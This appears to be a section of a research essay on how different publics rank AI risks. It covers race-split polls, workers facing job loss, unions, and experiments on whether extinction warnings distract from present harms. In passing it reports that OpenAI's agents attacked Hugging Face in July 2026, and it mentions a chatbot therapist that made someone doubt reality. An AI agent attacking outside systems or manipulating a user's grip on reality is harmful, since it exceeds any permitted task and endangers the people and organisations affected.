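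In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% had little or no concern. 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Fear of extinction is evidently no longer confined to specialists, but a national total is very weak evidence of what a minority thinks. For example, Black people make up about an eighth of American adults. If only half of them were concerned about human survival, the total would still be 73% as long as 76% of everyone else were concerned.

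### Who should set the rules

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger regulation of AI, polled 1,007 likely voters through online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. The sample included 185 Black and 702 white respondents. When asked to choose who should lead on AI safety standards, 67% of white voters chose the government and 20% chose the companies. Black voters split almost evenly, with 41% for the government, 40% for the companies and 19% unsure.

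| Position | Black voters | White voters |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat or mostly concerned about AI | 36% | 62% |
| Government should lead on safety standards | 41% | 67% |
| Companies must submit advanced models for review before release | 53% | 68% |
| Prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to regulatory guardrails | 23% | 22% |
| Congress should address the serious risk of losing control | 79% | 85% |
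| The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 79% | 89% |

Nearly four in five Black voters agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and they were just as willing as white voters to ban more powerful systems for now. The 26-point gap on safety standards is therefore unlikely to mean that Black voters don't take the larger dangers seriously. The question about standards measures whom people want in charge, not which risk they rank first. A person can fear an AI takeover and still trust engineers more than officials to prevent it.

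Still, sampling error isn't enough to explain a gap that large. The poll's stated margin of error of 4.2 points implies that weighting widened its margins by about a third, but even then the margin on the gap is only about 11 points. But the 6-point gap on losing control could easily be chance. The poll had only 55 Hispanic respondents, too few to analyse.

Distrust of government is an obvious possible explanation. The surveillance of Martin Luther King and of later protests gives Black Americans good reasons not to want federal officials in control of AI. Disapproval of President Trump can't explain much by itself. Although 88% of the Black respondents disapproved of him, so did 94% of Democrats of all races, and 67% of Democrats still wanted the government to lead. Black voters were 23% of those Democrats. If they answered as Black voters did overall, about 75% of the other Democrats must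 have chosen the government.

Black voters may still have a deeper distrust of the state, whoever is president. That would explain why the gap on government-led standards was so much larger than the gap on an off switch, which doesn't require officials to run anything. However, Black voters were also less supportive of a bill to protect employees who report dangers at AI companies (56%, against 74% of white voters). Most of that difference came from people who were unsure rather than opposed. And 24% of Black voters thought states shouldn't be allowed to regulate AI, compared with 16% of white voters, though a gap that size may be chance. This looks more like weaker support for AI regulation in general than a specific objection to the federal government.

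A simpler reason may be that Black voters were less worried about AI than white voters. In the first row of the table, 36% of Black voters were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 62% of white voters, a gap as large as the one on safety standards. People who are less worried about a technology usually see less need for officials to control it. Lower concern would also fit the more positive attitudes in the Michigan and British surveys. It can't explain everything, since most Black voters still wanted compulsory reviews.

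Age also explains some of the difference. Black respondents were younger on average, and only 49% of voters under 35 wanted the government to lead, compared with 75% of those over 64. But even if every Black respondent had been under 35, age alone would put the figure near 49%, not 41%. Education explains less, since 34% of Black respondents and 38% of white respondents had a degree.

The form of the questions probably matters too. Voters only had to agree or disagree with the statements about losing control and the off switch, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The question about standards gave an argument for each side and made voters choose. Careless answers could also produce both the 79% agreement and the even split, if people agreed with every statement and chose between the two arguments at random. They can't be the main cause, because the same respondents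 gave very consistent answers about Trump, but they may have made some results less accurate, especially since online panels of this kind have a poor record of measuring Black and Hispanic opinion.

The subject of the questions may also have affected the answers. The questions about reviews and safety tests mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to infrastructure, but not hiring, lending or wrongful arrest. A question about who should stop biased tenant-screening software might have produced quite different answers, since Black Americans have often looked to the federal government for protection under civil rights law.

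### What interviews add

Interviews can show why people hold an opinion, but not how many people hold it. For a 2021 study, Zion Mengesha and colleagues at Google asked 30 African American volunteers to keep a diary of times when voice recognition misunderstood them. Many felt that its makers hadn't had people like them in mind, and they changed how they spoke to get it to work. These humiliations are small compared with a wrongful arrest, but they happen often, and a poll about "AI bias" probably wouldn't capture them.

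In the same year, Min Kyung Lee and Katherine Rich combined interviews with an experiment in which people judged a skin cancer screening by either a doctor or an AI system. They focused particularly on Black Americans and on distrust of how medicine treats one's own racial group. People often trust a human's judgement more than a program's, but this preference largely disappeared among participants who distrusted the medical system. This supports the idea that experiencing discrimination by people can make a machine seem acceptable by comparison.

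Participants in both studies answered questions about technology they could use or easily imagine using. They were not asked to compare its risks with the risk of extinction or a power grab.

### Membership and experience

Belonging to an affected group is also different from having suffered the harm. A poll that compares Black and white voters groups a Black man who spent a night in jail because of a false match with Black men who have never had trouble with the police. If one in ten Black adults knew that an AI system had treated them unfairly, a poll with 185 Black respondents would include about 18 such people, and the margin of error on their answers would be about 23 points.

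Most people harmed by AI may not know it. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that only 18% of the British public had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits, and 24% had heard of it being used to judge whether borrowers will repay. Many of the Black respondents who were concerned about automated benefits decisions were therefore probably reacting to a description they had just read, and their concern may come more from experience of the benefits system than of AI.

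Unfamiliarity affects questions about catastrophe even more. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that 95% of Americans have heard at least a little about AI but most don't think about it much, so pollsters have to design their questions carefully. On some questions, around a fifth choose "not sure" when that option is offered. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 26% of Black voters and 19% of white voters were unsure whether they preferred a ban on more powerful AI or no regulation. If the poll had forced them to choose, their uncertainty would have looked like opinion.

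A pollster could test this better by asking people to choose between specific dangers, letting them say they are unsure, and asking separately whether an AI system has ever harmed them. The poll would also need many more minority respondents. Distinguishing a 55 to 45 split among Black adults from an even one takes about 385 Black respondents before allowing for weighting, and around 700 if weighting reduces precision as much as it did in the June poll.

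Those numbers are hard to reach. The Ada Lovelace Institute considered nine survey providers and aimed for 380 respondents from each minority group it studied. It met that target for Asian respondents, but the panel it chose had only 353 Black members. All were invited, and 198 took part. A British survey from December 2025, Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, recruited 250 Black and 250 South-East Asian adults in a sample of 2,911. The margin of error for each group is about 6 percentage points, which would be small enough to detect a clear preference but not a narrow one.

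Opinions may also have changed since these surveys. The two waves of *Pulse*, the Michigan and British surveys, and the June 2026 poll all took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack could have made loss of control seem more real to everyone, or mainly to people who follow technology news.

### Other countries

Most of this evidence is American or British, and attitudes elsewhere can be very different. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea and a median of 34% across all the countries. National figures don't show what minorities think, and the groups that face discrimination vary by country. Pollsters would need to survey Dalits and Muslims in India, for example, and Roma in Hungary. Uyghurs in Xinjiang, where police have used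 software to single them out, have perhaps the strongest reason to fear state use of AI, but they are missing from the data because nobody could safely run an honest poll there on the subject.

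## How people who face job loss rank the risks

People can join the group affected by AI-linked job loss within a few months, whereas they rarely change race. A translator with plenty of work in 2022 might have had very little by 2024. Polls about AI and jobs often lump together people who expect jobs to disappear somewhere in the economy, people who fear for their own job, and people who have already lost work to AI. There is plenty of data on general expectations and a fair amount on personal fear, but very little on the opinions of people who have lost work.

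### Other people's jobs and one's own

In June 2026, 71% of 3,488 US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

In Quinnipiac University's March poll of 1,397 adults, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of the 800 respondents with jobs were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Both figures had risen since April 2025, from 56% and 21%.

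These answers are consistent. If AI eliminated one job in six, the 70% who expect fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of those who think their own job is safe. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June found that 53% worried about job loss in their own household. That is much higher than Quinnipiac's 30% for people's own jobs, possibly because a household can contain several workers. If two earners each have a 30% chance of fearing for their job, and their fears are independent, the chance that at least one is afraid is 51% (1 − 0.7²).

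British workers gave similar answers in the survey for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). In April, 69% of 1,215 workers worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, but only 38% worried that AI would replace them.

| Group | Worried about economic impact of job losses | Expect AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates | Expect losses fast enough to cause civil unrest |
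|---|---|---|---|
| General public (2,000) | 69% | 57% | 22% |
| Workers (1,215 of the public sample) | 69% | 54% | 23% |
| University students (1,000) | 68% | 55% | 34% |
| Employers (506) | 63% | 37% | 10% |

The third of students who expect civil unrest think a near-term harm could turn into something much worse. A question that made them choose between "jobs" and "catastrophe" would misrepresent their view. Employers were calmer about the total number of jobs, perhaps because they will make many of the decisions. If AI meant they needed fewer staff, half would consider redundancies a straightforward business decision or a positive step.

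Expecting job losses also doesn't seem to make people more concerned about AI in general. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z (born between 1997 and 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. But Generation Z were slightly less likely to be very concerned about AI in general (35%, compared with 39% of baby boomers).

### People who have already lost work

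Axios' *Youth poll* (August 2026) reported that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer had replaced them with AI. Axios added that research suggests the actual share of job losses is smaller. Both could be true, because each respondent knows many people. If AI layoffs had hit just 0.6% of people at random, and each respondent would hear about any among 50 acquaintances, about 27% would have lost a job to AI or know someone who had.

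Surveys of particular occupations reach the people affected more directly. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, asked its members about generative AI. Of those who replied, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to it. About 800 of more than 12,000 members took part, and those who had lost work had more reason to reply. In a 2025 University of Cambridge report by Clementine Collett, 39% of 258 British novelists said that generative AI had already reduced their income.

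Unlike surveys, transaction records don't depend on who chooses to reply. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on the website Upwork after the release of ChatGPT. Those who offered writing and similar services got about 2% fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less exposed fields, and their monthly earnings fell by about 5%. These are averages, so some freelancers could have lost most of their work while others lost none.

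An employer's explanation for job cuts can be wrong. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union challenged the decision and said call volumes were rising. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. Anyone who had surveyed those 45 workers in July would have counted them as losing their jobs to AI.

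American employers announced about 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and gave AI as a reason for roughly 55,000 of them, or less than 5%, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. But companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it when it played a part.

None of this evidence shows how people who have lost work rank AI takeover. The experience could affect their opinion either way. An illustrator whose client replaced her with a program has seen that machines can do skilled work, which might make more powerful systems seem plausible. But she may think the program's pictures are bad and conclude that companies exaggerate what AI can do. She may also have no time to think about extinction because she is looking for work.

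An ordinary poll can't show how people who have lost jobs to AI rank the risks, because it would include too few of them. If 1% of adults had lost a job to AI, a sample of 2,000 would include about 20 such people. Researchers would do better to recruit through freelance platforms, unions or redundancy records, and to ask participants what evidence they have that AI caused their job loss.

### Jobs and loss of control

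The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. Since the two shares add up to about 160%, at least about 60% of adults must have rated both goals that important. The results therefore don't support dividing the public into one camp worried about jobs and another worried about control.

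The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that one respondent, the Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, was mainly concerned about job loss, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also brought up *Terminator*, a film in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and said that people relate to it. He is only one man, but his answer shows how somebody can name jobs first without dismissing the danger that AI could wipe out humanity.

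People consider job losses much more likely than extinction. In the ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, The Pulse of NH reported. Majorities in every income group saw a high risk to jobs. These totals don't show how many people saw both risks as high. It could be everyone who saw a high risk of extinction, or almost none of them.

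Other evidence suggests that the overlap is considerable. In a September CBS News poll of 2,051 adults, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. This is consistent with the Clearer Thinking study, which found a link between different fears.

Voters who had to choose tended to say that economic disruption worried them more than AI falling out of human control, according to *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. The article gives no percentages, so the difference may be small. It also concerns voters in general, most of whom have not lost work to AI.

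People who fear that AI will hurt the economy may not be thinking of their own jobs. In a spring 2026 Chapman University survey, AI harming the political process ranked third among Americans' fears and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. AI replacing people at work ranked much lower, though still in the top 25, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Some respondents who put economic disruption first may be thinking of a financial crash.

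All these polls gave people a list of dangers or a choice of answers. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) instead asked 330 Americans to describe their fears and hopes in their own words, before the researchers showed them anyone else's views. Reduced employment came up 144 times, uncontrollable AI 49 times and bias 26 times. If each mention came from a different person, 44% of participants named jobs, 15% loss of control and 8% bias.

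Jobs evidently come to mind first, although Moreira and colleagues write in their summary that the public fears AI getting out of control. Some participants do fear that, but it isn't the main result of these counts. The counts also don't measure how seriously people take each danger. A participant who wrote about jobs because the news that morning was about layoffs might have rated extinction just as highly if asked.

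The study also suggests that prominent advocates may not share the priorities of the groups they come from. The researchers collected the views of 100 influential people in AI from a list that Time magazine published in 2023. They showed each participant ten random pairs of those people's hopes and fears and asked which in each pair they would rather see money spent on. The priorities of the influential women and people of colour were a poor match for those of the women and people of colour among the participants. This evidence is weak because the study had only about 36 Black participants and used very broad categories, but it is a reason not to treat a well-known researcher's opinion as her group's.

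### What payroll records show

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford University paper that Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen first published in August 2025. It uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare workers in occupations that AI could affect heavily, such as software development and customer service, with workers in less exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed after late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

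The 13% figure is a decline relative to less exposed jobs. For every 100 young workers that firms would employ in exposed jobs if employment there had kept pace with less exposed jobs, they employ 87. Firms didn't necessarily dismiss the other 13 and may never have hired most of them. These people might not know that AI was involved, which makes them even harder for a survey to find than people who lost a job.

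Critics point out that the decline began soon after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies had reorganised work around it. Interest rates had also risen sharply in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. The Stanford researchers compared workers within the same firms, and the gap remained when they left out technology companies. Comparing workers within firms accounts for problems that affect a whole firm equally, but not for a general shift away from hiring junior staff.

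Broader studies found much less change. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and the internet spread. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and found no significant effect of chatbots on their earnings or hours.

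These results are compatible because average national employment can stay almost flat while finding a first job in software becomes much harder. Suppose young people in the most exposed occupations hold 2% of all jobs. A 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only 0.26%, which could easily be lost among ordinary economic changes.

In Britain, too, Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London found that companies and occupations more exposed to AI had reduced hiring, mostly for junior positions. According to a 2026 government review, the evidence that AI contributed is suggestive, but it is too early to establish the cause.

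The public's fears fit this pattern fairly well. In the King's survey, 38% thought junior staff in professional roles were among those most at risk, while 5% chose skilled manual workers such as plumbers. 45% of graduates worried about being replaced, compared with 34% of other workers, which makes sense because exposure to AI rises with education. When the researchers told people that entry-level vacancies had fallen by about a third since 2022, only 10% named AI as the main cause.

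But many people expect much larger job losses than have been measured. In Britain, 56% of the public considered it at least fairly likely that AI would eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, as Amodei suggested in 2025. A small change in junior hiring isn't evidence that this will happen, though it still could.

### What unions ask for

Unions have focused mostly on how employers use AI. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, launched its *Workers First Initiative on AI*. Its priorities include stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, training, transparency and civil rights, but not extinction or AI takeover. The Trades Union Congress, its British counterpart, published a strategy in August 2025 that called for workers to have a say in how AI develops and warned that the technology could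 otherwise widen inequality.

Both federations mostly leave out catastrophe prevention, and neither presents it as taking attention from workers. This omission is weak evidence about their priorities, since unions exist to bargain over pay and conditions and have no special role in preventing an engineered pandemic. It is even weaker evidence about workers' own views, because only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and freelance illustrators and translators usually have nobody who can bargain for them.

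Some unions have supported regulation of severe AI risks, though they may not share safety campaigners' fears. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA, which represents American actors, urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm that Encode Justice co-sponsored. Actors had already gone on strike over digital replicas of their faces and voices, so the union had its own reasons to want tighter control of AI companies. In 2025 the AFL-CIO opposed the proposed ban on state AI regulation, which would have blocked laws on both workplace software and catastrophic damage.

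In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 staff at Google DeepMind in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because they objected to the company selling AI to armed forces. That objection was about how people would use the technology, not about job losses or machines escaping control.

Unions sometimes accuse companies of overselling AI, but the accusations tend to be about jobs. The Finance Sector Union didn't believe that the bank's voice bot could do what managers claimed, and it was right. Someone who has watched a company exaggerate a chatbot's abilities may well suspect that warnings about superintelligence are marketing too. But a union can doubt a claim about call volumes without taking any view on systems that companies haven't built yet.

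Many people outside unions are also suspicious of employers and developers. In May 2026, 78% of Americans told CBS News that AI companies were trying to encourage the replacement of human workers. In the British survey, 65% of the public expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected everyone to share them fairly. These fears link job loss to elite power, because workers whom employers no longer need also lose the ability to strike.

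### Worrying about jobs while putting catastrophe first

Someone who faces job loss can worry most about their job and still want the government to deal with catastrophic risks first. The hypothetical claims clerk likewise worried most about hiring software but wanted the government to deal with a power grab first.

A truck driver might think there is a 60% chance that software will replace him within ten years and a 3% chance that AI will kill him and his family. He has good reason to spend more time worrying about his job. But nobody could compensate him if AI killed him and his family, whereas if he loses his job, the government can still pay him benefits, fund his training or tax the companies that gained.

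However, compensation for lost jobs is often poor. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania workers, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that years after losing long-held jobs at struggling companies, people were still earning about 25% less. A driver who knows this may reasonably want help with jobs first, especially if he doubts the government can do anything about AI takeover.

The cost of each policy also matters. Compulsory safety tests for the most powerful AI systems would cost the driver almost nothing, whereas supporting millions of unemployed people would require large tax increases. He could want the tests first simply because a government can introduce them sooner.

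Some policies would address fears about both job loss and catastrophic risk. Slower development would give workers more time to adapt and researchers more time to find dangerous behaviour. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too quickly. But some safety work could make job losses worse. A freight company won't trust its trucks to software that ignores instructions, so research that makes AI more obedient and reliable also makes it a better replacement for drivers.

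## Whether concern about one kind of risk crowds out the other

Many critics think that talk of AI takeover draws attention away from present harms such as job loss, although slower AI development might suit both workers and safety researchers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) covers arguments for this distraction hypothesis from Gebru, the philosopher David Thorstad and others. Thorstad adds that companies have a motive for such talk, because they can use it to look responsible while avoiding pressure over the harms they already cause.

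The complaint that talk of catastrophic AI risk distracts from present harms predates the extinction statement. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, experts said that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract people from pressing current issues. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

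"Attention" could mean public worry, news coverage, the time and money spent on research and campaigns, or legislators' work on laws. Each can change without the others. A newspaper could replace its reporting on wrongful arrests with stories about extinction while its readers stayed just as worried about the police. A legislature could spend a whole session on the most powerful AI models although most voters cared more about jobs. An experiment on readers therefore can't show what happens to a research budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out this limit.

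### Five headlines about extinction

The best evidence concerns individual worry. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered all 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

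Some participants read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with the opening lines of an article. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings.

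| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
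| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would be significant | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it for the number of tests they ran.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from it. Only the February increase is statistically convincing.

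The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. After reading about extinction, people seemed to think that biased decisions or job losses would matter less. The larger June experiment didn't repeat this result, and a simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points. The June estimate and its unadjusted p-value suggest that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely, so any distraction is probably small.

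Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely and that AI was more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of both kinds about the same. None of these ratings measures how worried people are or which risks they want the government to address first.

The article gives no results by race, income or occupation, so the effect on Black participants, or on illustrators who have lost work, could differ from the average. For the samples as a whole, the finding fits the correlations of nearly 0.5 between different AI worries in *Pulse* and the Clearer Thinking study.

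Participants saw only five headlines, and a single sitting can't show whether the effect fades within a week or builds up over years. By February 2024, there had also been months of news about the extinction statement and Hinton's departure from Google. If that coverage had already made people care less about bias, it would have affected the comparison group too, so the experiments couldn't have detected it.

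Years of coverage could also affect people through what it leaves out. If a newspaper runs one AI story a day and devotes 100 more of them a year to extinction, its readers get 100 fewer about other subjects. One such subject is automated benefits decisions, which most of the British public hadn't heard of in 2024 and so couldn't worry about. The experiments didn't recreate this situation, because nobody missed a story about bias by reading one about extinction, and the questionnaire then named the immediate harms for everyone. Hoes was suitably careful in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

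### Messages that don't move people

A campaign message can be a poor use of money even if it doesn't reduce concern about other risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four of 18 messages, and people chose the most and least compelling. The messages covered six themes, so participants saw each theme ten times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 6).

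Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's summary puts it last in every demographic group, but the detailed results place it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

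The ranking doesn't neatly separate present harms from catastrophes, since weapons of mass destruction did better than inequality. Discrimination wasn't a separate theme, and inequality was probably the closest to it. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can sharply lower its average. Without the message about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real, mental health would have averaged about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst equally often.

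Trippenbach and colleagues want more regulation of AI, including protection against extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want existential messages to fail. But they were also arguing for a strategy based on everyday harms, which the result supports. To explain the result, they suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers that have no link to their own lives, but they concede that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

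Believing in a danger isn't always enough to make someone act. A father might read about extinction, raise his estimate of the risk and remain just as worried about his daughter's chatbot, but sign nothing because he can't see what a signature would do. Similarly, people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw political action as a response to the risk to their own job, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

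A campaign for one cause can set back another even if nobody's opinions change. Suppose a group that cares about both extinction and jobs can afford one leaflet for 100,000 people, and that 1% of readers would write to a politician about extinction but 3% would write about jobs. If the group chooses extinction, its leaflet produces 1,000 letters instead of 3,000, although no reader has become less worried about work. An experiment on attitudes would not detect this loss.

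The test only ranked messages against each other, so a message in last place might still persuade some people. It also relied on what people said would persuade them. It was run nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which gave campaigners a real event to cite.

Campaigners may not have to choose which danger to stress if they can campaign for a policy instead. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that in an earlier round of research people supported six measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Its regulatory message listed measures including compulsory incident reports and an off switch. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and teenage suicides will lead to compulsory testing, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits.

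### Whether researchers compete

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who works with whom in the two fields. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and a language model, and found 6,442 about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were only about safety, 2,959 were only about ethics, and 609 were mixed.

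These totals are nearly equal, so neither field appears to have crowded out the other, but they depend on which conferences were counted. Two of the 12 specialise in AI's ethics and social effects, and they supplied 1,349 papers. If all of those were pure ethics papers, the other ten conferences published about 1,600 on ethics and more than 2,800 on safety. Roytburg and Miller also didn't count papers published outside conferences, and safety researchers publish many of these. Even a large gap wouldn't prove that one field had displaced the other, because someone who studies deceptive models might not otherwise have studied hiring software.

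Roytburg and Miller then mapped which authors had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. A chain of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

The paper calls this a schism, but some of its figures suggest a weaker divide. Five co-authorship steps connected 23.6% of pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, and an ethics author was slightly easier to connect to a random safety author than to another ethics author. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had work that matched both sets of keywords. Researchers seem to prefer working within their own field, but co-authorship doesn't show whether either field takes money or attention from the other.

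Disengagement and radical confrontation, the categories mentioned earlier from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, are among four ways a paper can treat the other field.

| Approach | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Keeping to one's own field | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledging the other field's concerns but working separately | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Working on shared problems while being open about disagreements | 59 |
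| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other field | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score each paper on engagement and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their measure can't detect a refusal. A paper on tenant screening that never mentions superintelligence counts as disengaged even if its author had no reason to mention it. The 95.4% figure is therefore poor evidence of hostility, and it isn't evidence of competition.

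Among the rarer approaches, radical confrontation was more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%), while bridging was more common in safety papers (2.14%) than in ethics papers (1.19%). These shares depend on difficult judgements. When the researchers first scored a sample themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement improved after they read its reasons and changed some of their own scores.

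One result partly supports the critics of AI safety. Papers that engaged with the other field mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did, but offered methods for reducing unfairness less often. Each of these differences could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, some researchers acknowledge discrimination without doing much about it.

### A filter that discriminates

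Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the fields work together on "bridging problems", which concern both. One such problem is that a safeguard against one harm can cause another. They cite a review finding that methods for reducing toxic language had biased models against marginalised groups. In 2021, for example, Albert Xu and colleagues showed that language models "detoxified" in this way became worse at handling African American English.

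A hypothetical example shows why neither field could easily solve this alone. A company uses a filter to screen a million messages, 10,000 of which are abusive. Of the 990,000 harmless messages, 99,000 are in African American English. The people who labelled the filter's training examples often mistook the dialect for rudeness. The company can choose between two settings for the filter.

| Setting | Abuse blocked | Harmless messages in the dialect blocked | Other harmless messages blocked |
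|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 9,000 (90%) | 5,940 (6%) | 17,820 (2%) |
| Stricter | 9,500 (95%) | 11,880 (12%) | 26,730 (3%) |

An engineer who looks only at totals would probably choose the stricter setting, because it blocks 500 more abusive messages and raises the share of harmless messages blocked only from 2.4% to 3.9%. An auditor who compares groups would object that speakers of the dialect write a tenth of the harmless messages but have 31% of the wrongful blocks, up from 25% at the looser setting.

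Applying a looser standard to the dialect would reduce the unfairness but let through more abuse, some of it aimed at other Black users. It would be better for the company to pay speakers of the dialect to relabel the examples, then retrain the filter and test its accuracy and fairness. If that works, the company can block more abuse with fewer wrongful blocks. A filter against catastrophic misuse could have the same problem, for instance if it blocked nurses' questions about pathogens because they were written in unfamiliar English.

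### News, searches and grants

Evidence about news coverage is limited. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support the view that alarming coverage of AI often matches existential themes. But a count of alarming headlines can't show whether those stories displaced coverage of near-term harms, such as biased software, or unrelated news, such as the release of a new phone.

According to Trippenbach and colleagues, worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low between August 2021 and September 2025, apart from a small peak when the extinction statement appeared. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Years of warnings about extinction evidently hadn't stopped the public from reacting to a present harm.

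One analyst used Google search data from 2022 and 2023 to test for displacement more directly. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, but searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Whittaker and Bender also gained Twitter followers faster around the time of the 2023 warnings, perhaps because journalists wanted a critic to quote.

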